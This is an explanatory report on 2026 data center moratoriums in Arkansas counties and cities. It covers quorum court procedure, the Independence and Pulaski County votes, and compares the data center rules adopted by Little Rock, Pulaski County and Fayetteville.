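# Data center moratoriums in Arkansas counties and cities outside Little Rock, 2026

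## How Arkansas counties and cities decide on data centers

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications to build data centers. *Arkansas Moratoria* (2026), an online list of such measures, showed none in force in the state as of April 2026. By late August, five counties had one, according to Platt (2026) in *MAP*, a survey for the news outlet Arkansas Advocate. They included Union, Carroll, Independence and Madison counties. The city of Russellville had also adopted a moratorium. Little Rock and Pulaski County, where residents had protested for months against two large projects, had not, despite repeated attempts by supporters. Supporters and opponents of moratoriums disagree about electricity bills, water, land and how much authority a county or city has to refuse a project. The disagreement about authority is hard to follow without knowing how local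 government in Arkansas works.

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building that houses networked computers, data storage and the equipment that connects them. Data centers run cloud computing and social media feeds, and more than 1,500 are planned across the country, according to a May primer in *Arkansas Explained* (Platt, 2026). Artificial intelligence needs much more computing power and more advanced hardware than those older services. Companies such as Google and Meta are racing to meet that demand. The result is larger projects that use more energy, according to the Arkansas Advocate's *Outside of Little Rock, Arkansas counties and cities move ahead* (2026).

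Builders and officials describe the size of a data center by its floor area and its power demand in megawatts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and it measures how fast a site draws electricity rather than the total it uses over time. WDRB, a television station in Louisville, Kentucky, reported that a 400 MW project there would draw enough to power about 400,000 homes, a rough average of a thousand homes per megawatt. The City of Little Rock's *Mayor Scott Proposes Stronger Regulations on Data Centers* uses the word "hyperscale" for centers that cover 250,000 square feet or more and use more than 50 MW, roughly the demand of 50,000 homes. The campus that the developer AVAIO Digital plans in Pulaski County would start at 150 MW and could grow to 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million homes.

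### Who decides

Who decides on a data center depends first on whether the site is inside a city. The county decides for unincorporated land, which is land outside every city's limits. The county's legislature is the quorum court, whose members are called justices of the peace, and its chief executive is the county judge. Voters elect the justices and the judge. These names come from an older system, and neither the quorum court nor the county judge hears a data center proposal as a court case.

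Quorum courts have nine justices in the least populous counties, eleven or thirteen in others and fifteen in Pulaski, the most populous, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Quorum Courts*. Each justice represents one district. The county judge chairs the monthly meeting and has no vote, but can veto what the court passes. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the entire membership, or nine justices in Pulaski. If the judge is absent, the justices choose one of their own to preside, and that justice has no veto under the statute in Justia's *2019 Arkansas Code* (2019).

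Arkansas counties operate under home rule, so they can write their own regulations as long as these are consistent with state law, according to the National Association of Counties' *Arkansas County Government Overview*. That condition matters for data centers because lawyers and officials disagree about what powers a 2023 state law leaves to local governments.

Inside a city, the city council decides, except in Little Rock, where a Board of Directors sits with the mayor and makes the decision. Pulaski County has two contested projects, one inside city limits and one outside. The Little Rock board has authority over Google's planned building at the Port of Little Rock, on land the city sold to the company, while the county's quorum court has authority over AVAIO's site near Wrightsville.

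A county moratorium therefore does not apply inside a city, and a city can expand by annexing land. In Mercer County, Kentucky, the county government passed a one-year moratorium while the small city of Burgin was considering whether to annex land for a data center. Sonka (2026), in *A Kentucky county passes a data center moratorium*, reported that the annexation would still allow the project to go ahead.

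Some Arkansas counties also have very little local review of data centers for a moratorium to pause. *Arkansas’ largest city approves new data center ordinance* (Platt, 2026) reports that Pulaski County has no zoning regulations like Little Rock's. In Independence County, Justice of the Peace Brad Covington told the Arkansas Advocate that no local rule required a company to go before any local authority before it bought land and built. In a county like that, a moratorium may be the first local control on data centers.

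Local governments also make decisions about data centers that don't involve land-use rules. They sell land, grant property tax breaks and sign nondisclosure agreements with companies whose names the public learns later. A dispute over secrecy reached federal court, where a judge ruled on whether two news outlets could publish details of an agreement about a data center in West Memphis (DeMillo, 2026, *Judge denies effort to block Arkansas outlets from publishing details*). Local governments can also issue industrial revenue bonds, which finance a private project and are meant to be repaid by the project, not taxpayers. Voters sometimes decide on these bonds directly, as they did in Clarksville in December (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

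### How an ordinance passes

A county makes local law by ordinance, using either the ordinary procedure or the emergency one. LegalFix's *§ 14-14-905. Adoption and amendment of ordinances generally* (2018) has the text for the ordinary procedure, and FindLaw's *Arkansas Code Title 14. Local Government § 14-14-908. Emergency ordinances* (2024) has the text for the emergency procedure.

| | Ordinary ordinance | Emergency ordinance |
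|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | A majority of all members: 8 of 15 in Pulaski | Two-thirds of all members: 10 of 15 in Pulaski |
| Readings | Three, on different days, unless two-thirds of the members waive the rule | No separate readings |
| County judge | Has seven days to sign or veto; without either, the ordinance becomes law | Must approve it before it takes effect immediately |
| Start date | 30 days after publication, or later | Immediately |
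| Justification | None | A declared and defined emergency affecting life, health, safety or property |

Only a justice of the peace can introduce a county ordinance, except for measures that citizens bring by petition. Wendell Griffen, the Democratic nominee for Pulaski County judge, wrote that county's draft data center rules, but Justice of the Peace Julie Blackwood sponsored them.

Faulkner County says committee members, interested parties and the county attorney exchange drafts of an ordinance until a committee is ready to send one to the full quorum court. The court can then pass the ordinance, defeat it, postpone it or refer it back for more study. In Pulaski County, the justices sent draft data center regulations to the planning department for a 90-day review in May, and in June they postponed a proposed moratorium until July (Platt, 2026, *Pulaski County quorum court member to resign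 amid ongoing data center debate*). When they passed regulations in September, the county judge had the usual seven days to decide whether to veto them, according to *MAP* (Platt, 2026), a later version of the August survey.

Both thresholds are based on the court's full membership, including anyone who is absent or declines to take a side. On May 26, for example, a one-year emergency moratorium in Pulaski County needed ten votes to pass. Eight justices voted for it, six voted against and one voted "present", which had the same effect as a no. The county clerk first recorded ten votes in favor and corrected the count two days later, according to *Data center moratorium in Arkansas’ most populous county didn’t pass, review finds* (Vrbin, 2026).

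Eight votes would have been enough for an ordinary ordinance. A bare majority can impose a moratorium by reading the ordinance on three different days, voting after the third reading and waiting 30 days for it to take effect, provided the county judge does not veto it. Ten justices could pass an ordinary ordinance in one evening by first waiving the readings. Declaring an emergency would also let them skip the 30-day wait, which matters if a developer might file an application in the meantime. The gap in votes is narrower in small counties, where a nine-member court needs five for an ordinary ordinance and six for an emergency one.

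### A pause, a ban, a zoning rule and a permit

Speakers at public meetings often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and the differences have legal consequences.

The law firm Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026) describes temporary moratoriums as regulatory "time-outs" meant to give a government time to rework its land-use rules. In 2023, for example, after a company called Green Digital sought a permit, the city of Harrison halted data centers and cryptocurrency mines for one year or until it had land-use standards for them. *Arkansas Moratoria* lists the measure as rescinded.

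A ban has no end date and does not promise any later rules. James Kay, the elected head of Woodford County, Kentucky, preferred a ban because he argued that companies would look for loopholes in regulations, News From The States reported. Arkansas officials doubt that they can impose one, and Pulaski's county attorney questioned even the one-year pause, citing the 2023 state law. Supporters replied that a measure that ends after a year is not a ban. Vrbin (2026) recorded this exchange in *Arkansas’ most populous county approves data center moratorium, but with exemption*. The supporters' reply is reasonable for a one-year pause but harder to make for the five years Independence County chose, since a developer looking for a site today is unlikely to wait that long.

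Zoning rules are permanent and apply to future projects. They divide land into districts and set what owners may build in each and the standards they must meet. Little Rock adopted such rules for data centers in June, with noise, landscaping and utility requirements, as KUAR's *Little Rock City Board passes data center ordinance* (2026) reported. A project that fits its district and meets the standards can normally go ahead. If a code has no category for data centers, officials may put them in one meant for something else. WUKY's *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium* (2026) includes a complaint that officials in another Kentucky county had treated a data center and its power plant as a "service establishment", a category meant for businesses like laundromats and hair salons.

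Officials use a conditional-use permit to review each proposal for a specific site, usually after public notice, and can refuse it or attach conditions. Pulaski County's May draft would have created such a permit for data centers above certain levels of electricity or water use, but it set no cap on either. Applicants would have had to disclose the expected effects on utilities and give the county "substantial evidence" that existing utility customers would not subsidize the new electrical equipment. Fayetteville's June proposal, described in Axios' *Fayetteville to weigh data center regulations* (2026), would have required Planning Commission approval for future data centers.

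A local government can use several of these tools in turn. A moratorium doesn't determine whether a particular project is a good one, but supporters usually argue that it gives the government time to write the zoning rules or the permit.

A moratorium also tends to let existing data centers keep operating, though some governments limit their growth. The nine-month moratorium in Durham County, North Carolina, covers expansions beyond 100,000 total square feet as well as new buildings, according to Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*. Projects that already have approval are usually exempt too, and new permanent rules often exempt them as well. WHYY's *‘A modest start’* noted that New Castle County, Delaware, did not apply its first zoning rules for data centers to projects already in the works.

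Deciding which projects count as "already in the works" can be the hardest part of drafting the rules. Pulaski's draft regulations would have exempted any project with final county approval or a binding agreement with a utility. AVAIO said it had contracted with the electric utility Entergy Arkansas for its first 150 MW. In the separate dispute over the moratorium, Griffen objected that the company had no permit or utility connections and so had no claim to an exemption. Both descriptions could be true, since a company can contract for power long before anyone builds the line.

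### Main events, May to December 2026

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May | Pulaski County's quorum court sends draft regulations for review | Platt |
| May 26 | The Pulaski court votes on a one-year moratorium | Vrbin |
| May 28 | The county clerk announces that the moratorium failed | Vrbin |
| June 2 | Little Rock's Board of Directors passes regulations | Platt |
| June 9 | The Pulaski court postpones a second moratorium proposal | Platt |
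| June | Union and Carroll counties adopt one-year moratoriums | Arkansas Advocate |
| June | Fayetteville passes regulations | Arkansas Advocate |
| July | Russellville adopts a six-month moratorium | Arkansas Advocate |
| August | Independence County adopts a five-year moratorium | Arkansas Advocate |
| August | The Arkansas Advocate reports on the spread of moratoriums outside Little Rock | Arkansas Advocate |
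| August | Madison County adopts a three-year moratorium | Platt |
| August | Fayetteville adds further restrictions | Platt |
| August 21 | State Sen. Fred Love proposes a resolution encouraging a statewide moratorium | Platt |
| September 2 | A federal judge refuses to block publication of details about the West Memphis agreement | DeMillo |
| September | The Pulaski court passes regulations | Platt |
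| December 1 | Clarksville voters approve bonds for a data center | Platt |

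## The case for pausing first: the counties and cities that adopted moratoriums

At least two of the five Arkansas counties with data center moratoriums by late August 2026 had no known project to stop. Platt reported in August that the number of Arkansas communities rejecting or limiting data centers was growing faster than the number publicly considering one. Supporters of these pauses mostly argue that a halt should be in place before a company arrives, because they expect to have less say afterward.

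### The moratoriums adopted by late August

| Place | Adopted | Vote | Length | Ends | What it halts | Known local project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union County | June | Passed | One year | About June 2027 | New data centers | None named |
| Carroll County | June | Passed | One year | About June 2027 | New data centers | None named |
| Russellville | July 16 | Passed | Six months | About January 2027 | Accepting, processing and approving applications inside the city | None named |
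| Independence County | August 10 | Unanimous | Five years | August 31, 2031 | New commercial data centers | None |
| Madison County | Week of August 17 | Unanimous | Three years | About August 2029 | New data centers | None |

The end date for Independence County comes from *Independence County dice “no” a los centros de datos hasta 2031* (Rosero, 2026), an article for the Colombian news site HSB Noticias. The other end dates are calculated from the month of adoption, so they are a few weeks early for any ordinance that took effect later.

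Platt counted five counties with moratoriums as of August 24, one more than the table shows, but the article's text does not name the fifth. Like the other four, it has a quorum court with a Republican majority. Its pause lasts at most three years, because Platt ranked Madison County's three-year pause second-longest in the state, behind Independence County's.

Neither Platt nor the Arkansas Advocate mentions an exemption for a particular project in any of these moratoriums, and exemptions are easier to leave out where no company is asking for one. In Pulaski County, by contrast, the version that failed in May would have exempted AVAIO's site near Wrightsville.

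Russellville's pause stops at the city limits, so a developer could choose a site just beyond them.

It is less clear whether a developer had approached Union or Carroll County before June. The Arkansas Advocate's account of their pauses mentions no company or site, but that is weaker evidence than the Independence County judge's statement that there were no proposals there. For Russellville, Govly's *July 7, 2026 Finance Committee Agenda Prep Meeting* (2026), a summary of a meeting nine days before the vote, refers to "potential future" data centers and names no company.

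### Independence County's five years

Supporters of Independence County's moratorium, the longest adopted, have explained their reasons most fully. White River Now, a local news outlet, first reported the vote, and the Arkansas Advocate then interviewed two of the officials involved.

Brad Covington, a Republican justice of the peace, said the county could not support the needs of a data center, "nor would we want to." He said residents did not want or need one, and that it would bring relatively few jobs and little money. Tammy Pearce, another member of the quorum court, worried about how much water and electricity a large data center might use, according to Rosero.

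County Judge Kevin Jeffrey, also a Republican, was more tentative. He said the court had been following events in Arkansas and other states, and that the questions "seemed to have gotten more intense than the answers." He wanted the county to prepare early and avoid regrets, and he expected many of the questions to be answered over time.

Covington's reasons count against ever having a data center in the county, unless the facts about jobs, power and water change, while Jeffrey's are reasons to wait. The ordinance's stated purpose is closer to Jeffrey's position. Rosero describes the ordinance as giving the county time to investigate data centers and their possible harms before it sets up permanent permits or regulations.

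The ordinance covers "commercial" data centers, which presumably leaves a hospital or school free to run its own server room.

### The wind turbine precedent

Covington told the Arkansas Advocate that a recent dispute over wind turbines "absolutely" contributed to the vote. In October 2025, the quorum court passed a three-year ban on turbines. Around June 2026, the county learned that a company had dozens of contracts to build turbines, all signed before the ban. Covington was struck by how much a company could do "behind the scenes" when no local rule required it to come forward. He thought a data center or a cryptocurrency mine could arrive the same way.

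The episode is good evidence for acting early. The county banned turbines after the company had signed its contracts, and an earlier ban might have prevented those contracts.

It also gives a reason not to overstate what the data center moratorium achieved. If a company could collect dozens of turbine contracts without county officials hearing of it, a data center developer could have secured land just as quietly. "No known project" means only that nobody has told the county about one. Covington complained that companies had no duty to disclose land deals, and the Arkansas Advocate does not describe any new requirement to do so. A rule requiring notice to the county would address that complaint more directly than a halt on construction.

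Other Arkansas counties had already used moratoriums against energy projects. In June 2025, Newton County's quorum court passed an emergency ordinance barring new wind farms for the rest of the year. Newton was the fifth county in the state to adopt such a ban, according to OK Energy Today's *Another county in Arkansas bans wind farms* (2025).

Carroll County took the slower route of separate readings for its moratorium on industrial wind and solar projects. Its justices of the peace approved the second reading 8–0 in April 2025, with two members absent and one seat vacant. Eureka Springs Times-Echo's *Quorum court approves 2nd reading on moratorium* described tension at the court's meetings over the previous two years as nearly constant. The justices gave final approval on May 20, after asking whether Act 945, a new state law regulating wind farms, would override their ordinance. Deputy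 prosecuting attorney Steven Simmons told them the two would not conflict, as Eureka Springs Times-Echo's *Attorney* (2025) reported.

Two of the four named counties had paused another kind of large rural project within about a year of pausing data centers. Their justices knew the procedure, and Carroll's had recently heard from a county lawyer that a local pause could coexist with a state law on the same subject. This probably made it easier to pass a data center moratorium without a local project to mobilize residents. But Simmons's advice concerned wind farms, and data centers fall under a different state law.

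### Acting before a company has a claim

A company that has bought land, signed a power contract or filed an application can argue that it relied on the existing rules. A government that then pauses approvals has to exempt the company or risk a lawsuit. If the government pauses approvals before any company has taken these steps, there may be nobody in a position to object.

In a resolution, the board of Woodbury County, Iowa, found that accepting applications during a study could undermine the study and expose the county to incompatible land uses. The board called temporary moratoriums "of reasonable duration" a recognized and lawful way to keep developers from building under outdated rules.

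Hill County, a rural county in North Texas, adopted its pause after a developer had made commitments. In May 2026 its commissioners approved a moratorium of up to one year, apparently the first by a Texas county. The developer, RCM Hill, sued in federal court on May 27, asking for $100 million in damages. It said it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and that the pause threatened its ability to meet state requirements for seeking a grid connection, The Texas Tribune reported. On June 4, two weeks after adopting the pause, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it and adopted a checklist for data center developers in its place. County Judge Shane Brassell said he would have loved to stop every project. He still called the moratorium a success, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground.

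Hill County gave up before any court ruled, so the case offers little guidance on the law. Texas counties also typically lack the power to block development, so the developer's claim that the county had exceeded its authority was more threatening there than it might be in Arkansas. The financial pressure does carry over to Arkansas. RCM Hill could point to land under contract and name a sum, which a company that has spent nothing in Independence or Madison County would struggle to do.

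An early pause therefore reduces the risk of a claim for damages, but a developer who arrives in 2028 could still argue that the county had no power to adopt the pause.

Timing may also explain part of the contrast with Pulaski County. Independence and Madison counties had no project to exempt, while Pulaski's justices had to decide whether to exempt a company that said it already had a contract for power. On the night of the May vote, a vice president of Entergy Arkansas gave the justices a presentation in favor of data centers, Vrbin reported.

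### Electricity, water and local benefits

Covington's claim that Independence County could not support a data center is plausible for a large one. The first phase of AVAIO's data center in Pulaski County would need 150 MW, and a rural power system is unlikely to have that much to spare.

But developers of large data centers usually expect someone to build new lines, and sometimes new power plants. A quorum court does not decide who builds them or who pays, which are the harder questions. The Arkansas Advocate's account gives no estimate of the local utilities' spare capacity, and because no project has been proposed, there is no demand figure to compare with one. The argument is therefore stronger as a reason to study the utilities' capacity than as evidence that they have none to spare.

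Rosero notes that a data center's water use varies a great deal with its cooling system, and that Serverfarm, which is building a data center in Clarksville, says its closed-loop system will keep water use low. A county worried about water could require that kind of cooling. A moratorium blocks efficient and wasteful designs alike, which makes sense while officials are learning to tell them apart but less sense afterward.

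Contrary to Covington, supporters of data centers in Pulaski County say the projects bring jobs and tax revenue. Neither side can give a figure for Independence County without a proposal to examine. A county loses very little by pausing while no developer is interested. It loses more only if a company that would have made a good offer looks elsewhere, and the county may never learn what it lost. This makes it easy for a county to adopt a pause and then leave it in place too long.

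Russellville's council was still willing to recruit other businesses. At the meeting where it paused data centers, it also approved a reimbursement agreement tied to a Texas Roadhouse restaurant, according to Govly's *July 16, 2026 City Council Meeting* (2026). Officials expected the restaurant to create 120 jobs and generate about $160,000 a year in sales tax, and the agreement let the city recover money if the project fell short. The council debated how such incentives would affect later retail projects and stressed the need for a clear policy.

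### Whether a pause is for study

One way to test whether a moratorium is really buying time to write rules is to see whether anyone has started writing them.

In Russellville, Council Member Justin Keller sponsored an ordinance that halted applications and created a temporary committee to study data centers and recommend legislation. Keller proposed a term of 18 months, but the council cut it to six before passing the ordinance, according to GatherGov's *Russellville, Arkansas Development News* (2026), an automated summary of the meeting.

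The committee held a work session on August 18, about a month into the pause. Its members discussed forming subcommittees on these subjects:

- land use and zoning
- whether a data center would suit its surroundings
- noise and operations
- electrical infrastructure
- water resources
- stormwater and environmental protection
- monitoring and enforcement

They also considered requiring land reclamation bonds, which would pay to restore a site if its owner abandoned it. They emphasized writing rules that would hold up in court and recording the subcommittee meetings. The committee planned to review progress on September 14, according to Govly's *August 18, 2026 Data Center Committee Work Session* (2026). The committee is using the pause for study, but that schedule would leave only about four months to finish rules on seven subjects before the pause ends. The council may have to choose between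 extending the pause and adopting incomplete rules.

The City of Little Rock's unsuccessful proposal, *An Ordinance to Establish a Temporary Eighteen-(18) Month Moratorium*, would also have tied the halt to required studies of the effects on water, wastewater, noise and emergency infrastructure, and to public disclosures. It included a procedure for administrative relief, which the Arkansas Advocate's and Platt's accounts of the county pauses do not mention.

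Independence County's moratorium lasts five years, ten times as long as Russellville's. The Arkansas Advocate mentions no committee, consultant or deadline for draft rules in the county. It is also hard to argue that writing rules takes five years, because Fayetteville adopted and tightened its regulations within one summer, and Pulaski County's justices passed theirs about four months after sending a draft out for review.

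Jeffrey's remarks suggest a better defense of a long pause. A county can learn by watching other places, and some questions cannot be answered until large data centers have run for a while. Two of the six large projects proposed in Arkansas were under construction in August. Once they have operated for a year or two, Independence County could look at actual water use, noise, tax payments and jobs instead of forecasts. A small county without specialist staff may learn more that way than from a study it commissions now.

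That reasoning could support a pause of two or three years, which is about what Madison County chose. It is harder to justify five years that way, especially when the quorum court could adopt a shorter pause and renew it if the answers took longer. Each renewal would also make the justices explain what they had learned. Under a five-year ordinance, the halt continues until August 2031 even if the justices do nothing.

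On the evidence so far, Independence County's moratorium works as a ban until 2031, whatever its stated purpose. A later quorum court could repeal it, as Harrison's city council did with its own moratorium in 2023. Appointing someone to study the question would be the clearest sign that the county intends to do so.

### Party and public opinion

Efforts to pause data centers in Arkansas have done better where Republicans dominate. All five quorum courts that adopted moratoriums have Republican majorities, while repeated attempts have failed in Pulaski County, where Democrats hold the majority. Seats on Little Rock's board are officially nonpartisan.

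This partisan pattern is weak evidence about party doctrine. Arkansas is heavily Republican, so a quorum court picked at random would probably have a Republican majority too. The Democratic side of the comparison rests mainly on Pulaski County, which differs in other important ways because it has a large project on its unincorporated land and a developer arguing for an exemption. Its May proposal won a majority but fell short of the higher threshold for an emergency ordinance. If the justices had used the ordinary procedure and kept those votes, the pattern would look much weaker.

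Nationally, the opposition comes from both parties. New York enacted the first statewide moratorium, and weeks later the Republican governor of Texas ordered a temporary halt to approvals of new data centers, the Arkansas Advocate reported.

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans said they would oppose building AI data centers near them, and Vrbin reported that this held regardless of political affiliation. Fewer people, 53%, said they would oppose living near a nuclear power plant.

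The Gallup result helps explain why a justice of the peace in either party might see little political risk in voting for a pause. But it is a national figure and does not measure opinion in Independence or Union County. It also covers views on a nearby data center, not on whether a local government should halt all applications for one year or five. Someone could oppose a data center down the road and still prefer strict zoning to a moratorium, or object to one site and accept another across the county.

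## The case for rules without a pause: Little Rock, Pulaski County and Fayetteville

Residents protested most in Little Rock and Pulaski County, but neither adopted a pause. Officials there had to decide what to do about companies that had already bought land or contracted for power. They also heard repeated warnings that a pause might be illegal. Little Rock passed permanent rules in June, and Pulaski County did so in September. Fayetteville, in northwest Arkansas, also chose rules, although none of the five projects that Platt listed in May was there.

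### Pulaski County's failed pause

On May 12, Wendell Griffen argued for regulation at a county meeting, to an audience that News From The States described as standing-room-only. Phil Stowers, a Republican justice of the peace, angered members of the public that month by interrupting Griffen. The quorum court then sent Griffen's draft rules to the planning department for a 90-day review. An online petition, *Petition to Quorum Court re*, asked the justices to take the draft back and act on it. It also called for the county to stop issuing permits for "high-intensity digital facilities" until it had rules.

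On May 26, the justices took up a one-year emergency moratorium. Stowers supported an amendment to exempt AVAIO's project near Wrightsville, because the company had "spent a heck of a lot of money to invest in this community." The amendment passed with eight votes, the minimum for a majority, Vrbin reported. The moratorium also received eight votes, two short of the ten it needed, but the county clerk mistakenly recorded ten.

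Accounts of that night differ slightly. Lenora (2026), in *Pulaski County announces miscount in data center moratorium vote*, reports that Little Rock Public Radio counted five votes against and two of "present", while the clerk counted six and one. Lenora also reports that the ordinance exempted both contested projects, while Vrbin mentions only AVAIO's. The second difference matters little in practice because Google's site is inside the city.

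Neither account lists how each justice voted, so it is hard to know whether the moratorium would have come closer to ten votes without the exemption.

Justice of the Peace Julie Blackwood called the miscount "shocking" and promised to reintroduce the ordinance. Vrbin reported that Griffen accepted the miscount as an honest mistake at the end of a long meeting and blamed fatigue from an "unscheduled infomercial" by AVAIO and other data center supporters.

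On June 9 the justices postponed the next attempt at a moratorium until July. Stowers warned that a moratorium would put the county in legal jeopardy. He also welcomed the delay because it gave the Little Rock Regional Chamber, the area's business association, time "to get other projects in the pipeline." He voted to postpone and left before the public comment period.

Stowers resigned that week after more than 20 years on the court. In his letter, he described recent court business as contentious enough to distract from his "work/life balance", and he declined to say more, according to Platt. The passages Platt quoted do not mention the data center dispute, though it is the obvious candidate for the business he meant.

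Supporters of a pause argue that developers will use the months of drafting to get ahead of the rules. Stowers's remark about the pipeline supports this argument, since Stowers opposed the pause and still described the delay as a chance to do roughly that. No later report names a new Pulaski County project that used the gap, but the county had neither a pause nor rules from May until September.

The regulations moved faster after the review period ended. The court's agenda committee advanced them on August 11, about 90 days after Griffen's appearance, and the full court passed them in September. It is unclear whether County Judge Barry Hyde vetoed them.

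### Griffen's election

Griffen had already beaten Hyde in the Democratic primary in March. On November 3 he won the county judge's office with 65.53% of the vote to Republican Michael Rushin's 34.47% (Wingfield, 2026, *Griffen elected county judge in Little Rock*).

Griffen had made data center regulation central to his campaign, so the result shows at least that the position did him no serious harm. It is weaker evidence that voters wanted a moratorium. Wingfield described opposition to data centers in the race as bipartisan and did not give Rushin's position. If both candidates opposed the projects, voters had to choose between them on other grounds.

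In the new job, Griffen could veto an attempt to weaken the rules, but an emergency moratorium would still need votes from ten justices, and in May it had only eight.

Griffen has not asked for a permanent ban either. After the May vote, he wrote that the county should be open to new business projects "regulated in fair, transparent, and effective ways."

### Little Rock's Ordinance 22,784

Mayor Frank Scott Jr. joined supporters of the two local projects at a press conference in May and announced his support for regulation the following week. His first proposal covered only data centers that met both a floor-area and a power threshold, so a building below either one would have been exempt.

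By May 26 the city's lawyers had changed this. The City of Little Rock's *An Ordinance to Establish Clear Standards for the Development of Data Centers* (2026), a draft from that day, defined three sizes:

- An accessory data center has more than 10,000 and up to 25,000 square feet, draws more than 5 and up to 15 MW, and serves another business on the site.
- A major data center has up to 250,000 square feet or draws up to 75 MW.
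- A hyperscale data center exceeds either of those limits, or has more than one main building on a single parcel.

The power threshold went up from 50 to 75 MW, but changing "and" to "or" between the power and floor-area criteria mattered more. Google's planned 300,000-square-foot building counts as hyperscale by its floor area alone.

The draft allowed hyperscale centers only in the heavy industrial district, where they were a permitted use, like a foundry or a grain elevator. A project there that met the standards would need no special permit. Major centers would need a conditional-use permit in the lighter industrial districts.

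The City of Little Rock's *Board of Directors Communication* (2026), the staff memo for the June 2 meeting, describes a stricter ordinance than the May 26 draft. It lists special use permits for all major developments, renewable energy requirements, community benefits agreements and "decommissioning and financial assurance requirements," none of which are in the draft. The board could have added them on June 2, but later city documents suggest that it didn't. A July proposal refers to the ordinance by the draft's title rather than the memo's, and an August proposal states that the zoning code still lacked adequate rules on conditional use and public benefits. The memo therefore probably overstates what Little Rock requires.

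The draft prohibits cooling systems that use water once and discharge it, and systems that rely only on evaporating drinking water. It also limits water use to half a liter per kilowatt-hour of electricity, although the number is in brackets, which usually means that drafters have not settled it. Under that limit, a center running steadily at 75 MW could use about 240,000 gallons a day, and one running at 150 MW could use twice as much.

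The draft sets noise limits at the neighbor's property line. Next to residential land, the limit is 60 decibels by day and 50 at night, with a separate limit for low-frequency hum. Where the area is already louder than that, the data center may not add to the noise. The operator must test the sound level within 90 days of opening and every year after, and larger centers need a permanent monitor. An operator who breaks the limit has 30 days to submit a plan and 180 days to comply. The limits do not apply when generators run during a power outage.

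The draft also requires hyperscale buildings to be set back "one thousand 900 feet" from non-industrial land. Someone apparently reduced the distance from 1,000 feet to 900 and left the old words in.

The board passed the ordinance on June 2 after a nearly five-hour meeting. Many speakers asked the directors to adopt a temporary moratorium while the city wrote stronger rules. Several directors answered that some regulation was better than none, and Scott said the city could strengthen the ordinance as it learned more about Google's plans. He also said that a 2023 state law, Act 851, prevented an outright ban. Platt reported that two directors were absent and that no dissent was audible in the voice vote.

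### Little Rock's two proposals for a pause

The argument returned to the board's agenda twice that summer, with very different proposals.

The City of Little Rock's *An Ordinance to Amend Little Rock, Ark., Ordinance No. 22,784*, on the agenda for July 7, would have stopped the city from accepting hyperscale applications until January 1, 2027. It exempted one 300,000-square-foot Willowbend Capital facility covered by an agreement the city had authorized in April 2025. The size and date match those of Google's project at the port. The ordinance would therefore have blocked unannounced projects for about six months while allowing the project people were protesting to continue.

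The August 4 proposal, the City of Little Rock's *Temporary Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium & Public Review Ordinance*, was much stronger. It would have barred city officials from approving building, grading or site plans for hyperscale centers for 18 months. Within 60 days, the city manager would have had to start assembling and publishing existing agreements with developers, including those on tax breaks and utility capacity. The city would have held a public hearing every six months while the required studies were under way. The board could have ended the pause early once it had new zoning rules.

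A company could win an exemption only by showing that it had a final city permit or land-use approval no longer open to appeal and had spent substantially in reliance on it. Land purchases, legal fees and feasibility studies would generally not have counted toward that spending. Google would have had difficulty meeting that test. Its representative, Laurel Brown, told the board on June 2 that the company had not made a final decision to build, and it was still waiting for state and federal approvals related to wetlands. Unless Google already held a final city approval and had started spending on the site, the August proposal would probably have stopped its project for 18 months.

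The August draft also included a finding that the zoning code lacked adequate standards for noise, monitoring and review. The board had adopted an ordinance with standards on those subjects in June, so to accept the finding, directors would have had to concede that their ordinance was inadequate.

Another finding concerned the risk from very large, specialized buildings, with a closed distribution complex and a closed wind turbine factory at the port as examples. That is a good argument for requiring developers to set money aside for removing or reusing a site, which the June draft did not require. Justice of the Peace Natalie Capps raised the same issue in the county when she asked what would happen to AVAIO's center if demand disappeared. AVAIO's project manager, Thomas Nessel, said decommissioning "has not been a focus" but that the company was willing to consider it.

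Little Rock had adopted neither proposal by August 12, when the Arkansas Advocate reported, without giving vote counts, that the city had repeatedly failed to pass a moratorium. The July draft ends with the typed line "PASSED: July 7, 2026", but it has no ordinance number or signatures, so the line looks like part of the form rather than a record of the vote.

### Fayetteville's additions

In August, Fayetteville's city council added to the rules it had passed in June, as Platt reported. Developers must submit more documents and follow the city's existing wastewater rules, including those on pretreatment, the cleaning of industrial wastewater before it enters the sewers. A company that wants to expand must have its city permit amended.

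Fayetteville's August rules also require battery storage, instead of generators, as the primary source of backup power. Little Rock's draft accepts diesel generators that meet the federal government's Tier 4 emission standards and limits routine testing to weekdays between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. Fayetteville's approach removes more of the noise and exhaust, at least in a short outage, but the word "primary" may allow generators in a long one.

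Fayetteville revised its rules within about two months without halting applications in the meantime. That supports Scott's claim that a city can regulate first and tighten later. This was easier in Fayetteville, though, because no announced project would have benefited from the weaker rules.

### The three sets of rules compared

The Little Rock column below is based on the May 26 draft, and the Pulaski column is based on the draft Griffen wrote. The planning department reviewed that draft for three months before the justices passed regulations, so the final rules may differ from it.

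| | Little Rock | Pulaski County | Fayetteville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | All data centers, with stricter rules above 25,000 square feet or 15 MW, and again above 250,000 square feet or 75 MW | Set by electricity or water use | Not reported |
| Approval | No special permit for hyperscale centers in the heavy industrial district | Conditional-use permit | Planning Commission, as proposed in June |
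| Disclosure | Water report, noise study and utility letter, then annual reports | Public notice and expected effects on utilities | Additional documents, added in August |
| Water | Limits on cooling systems and on water per kilowatt-hour | No cap | Existing wastewater and pretreatment rules |
| Noise | Decibel limits at the property line | Not reported | Not reported |
| Backup power | Tier 4 diesel generators allowed | Not reported | Batteries as the primary source |
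| Utility costs | Letter on capacity and needed upgrades | "Substantial evidence" that existing customers won't subsidize new equipment | Not reported |
| Projects under way | No exemption in the text | Exempt with final county approval or a binding utility agreement | Expansions need a permit amendment |

Little Rock's rules are strongest on physical effects that an inspector can measure. Pulaski County's draft focused more on money and would have required a company to certify whether it was paying for all the new infrastructure or other customers would pay some of the cost.

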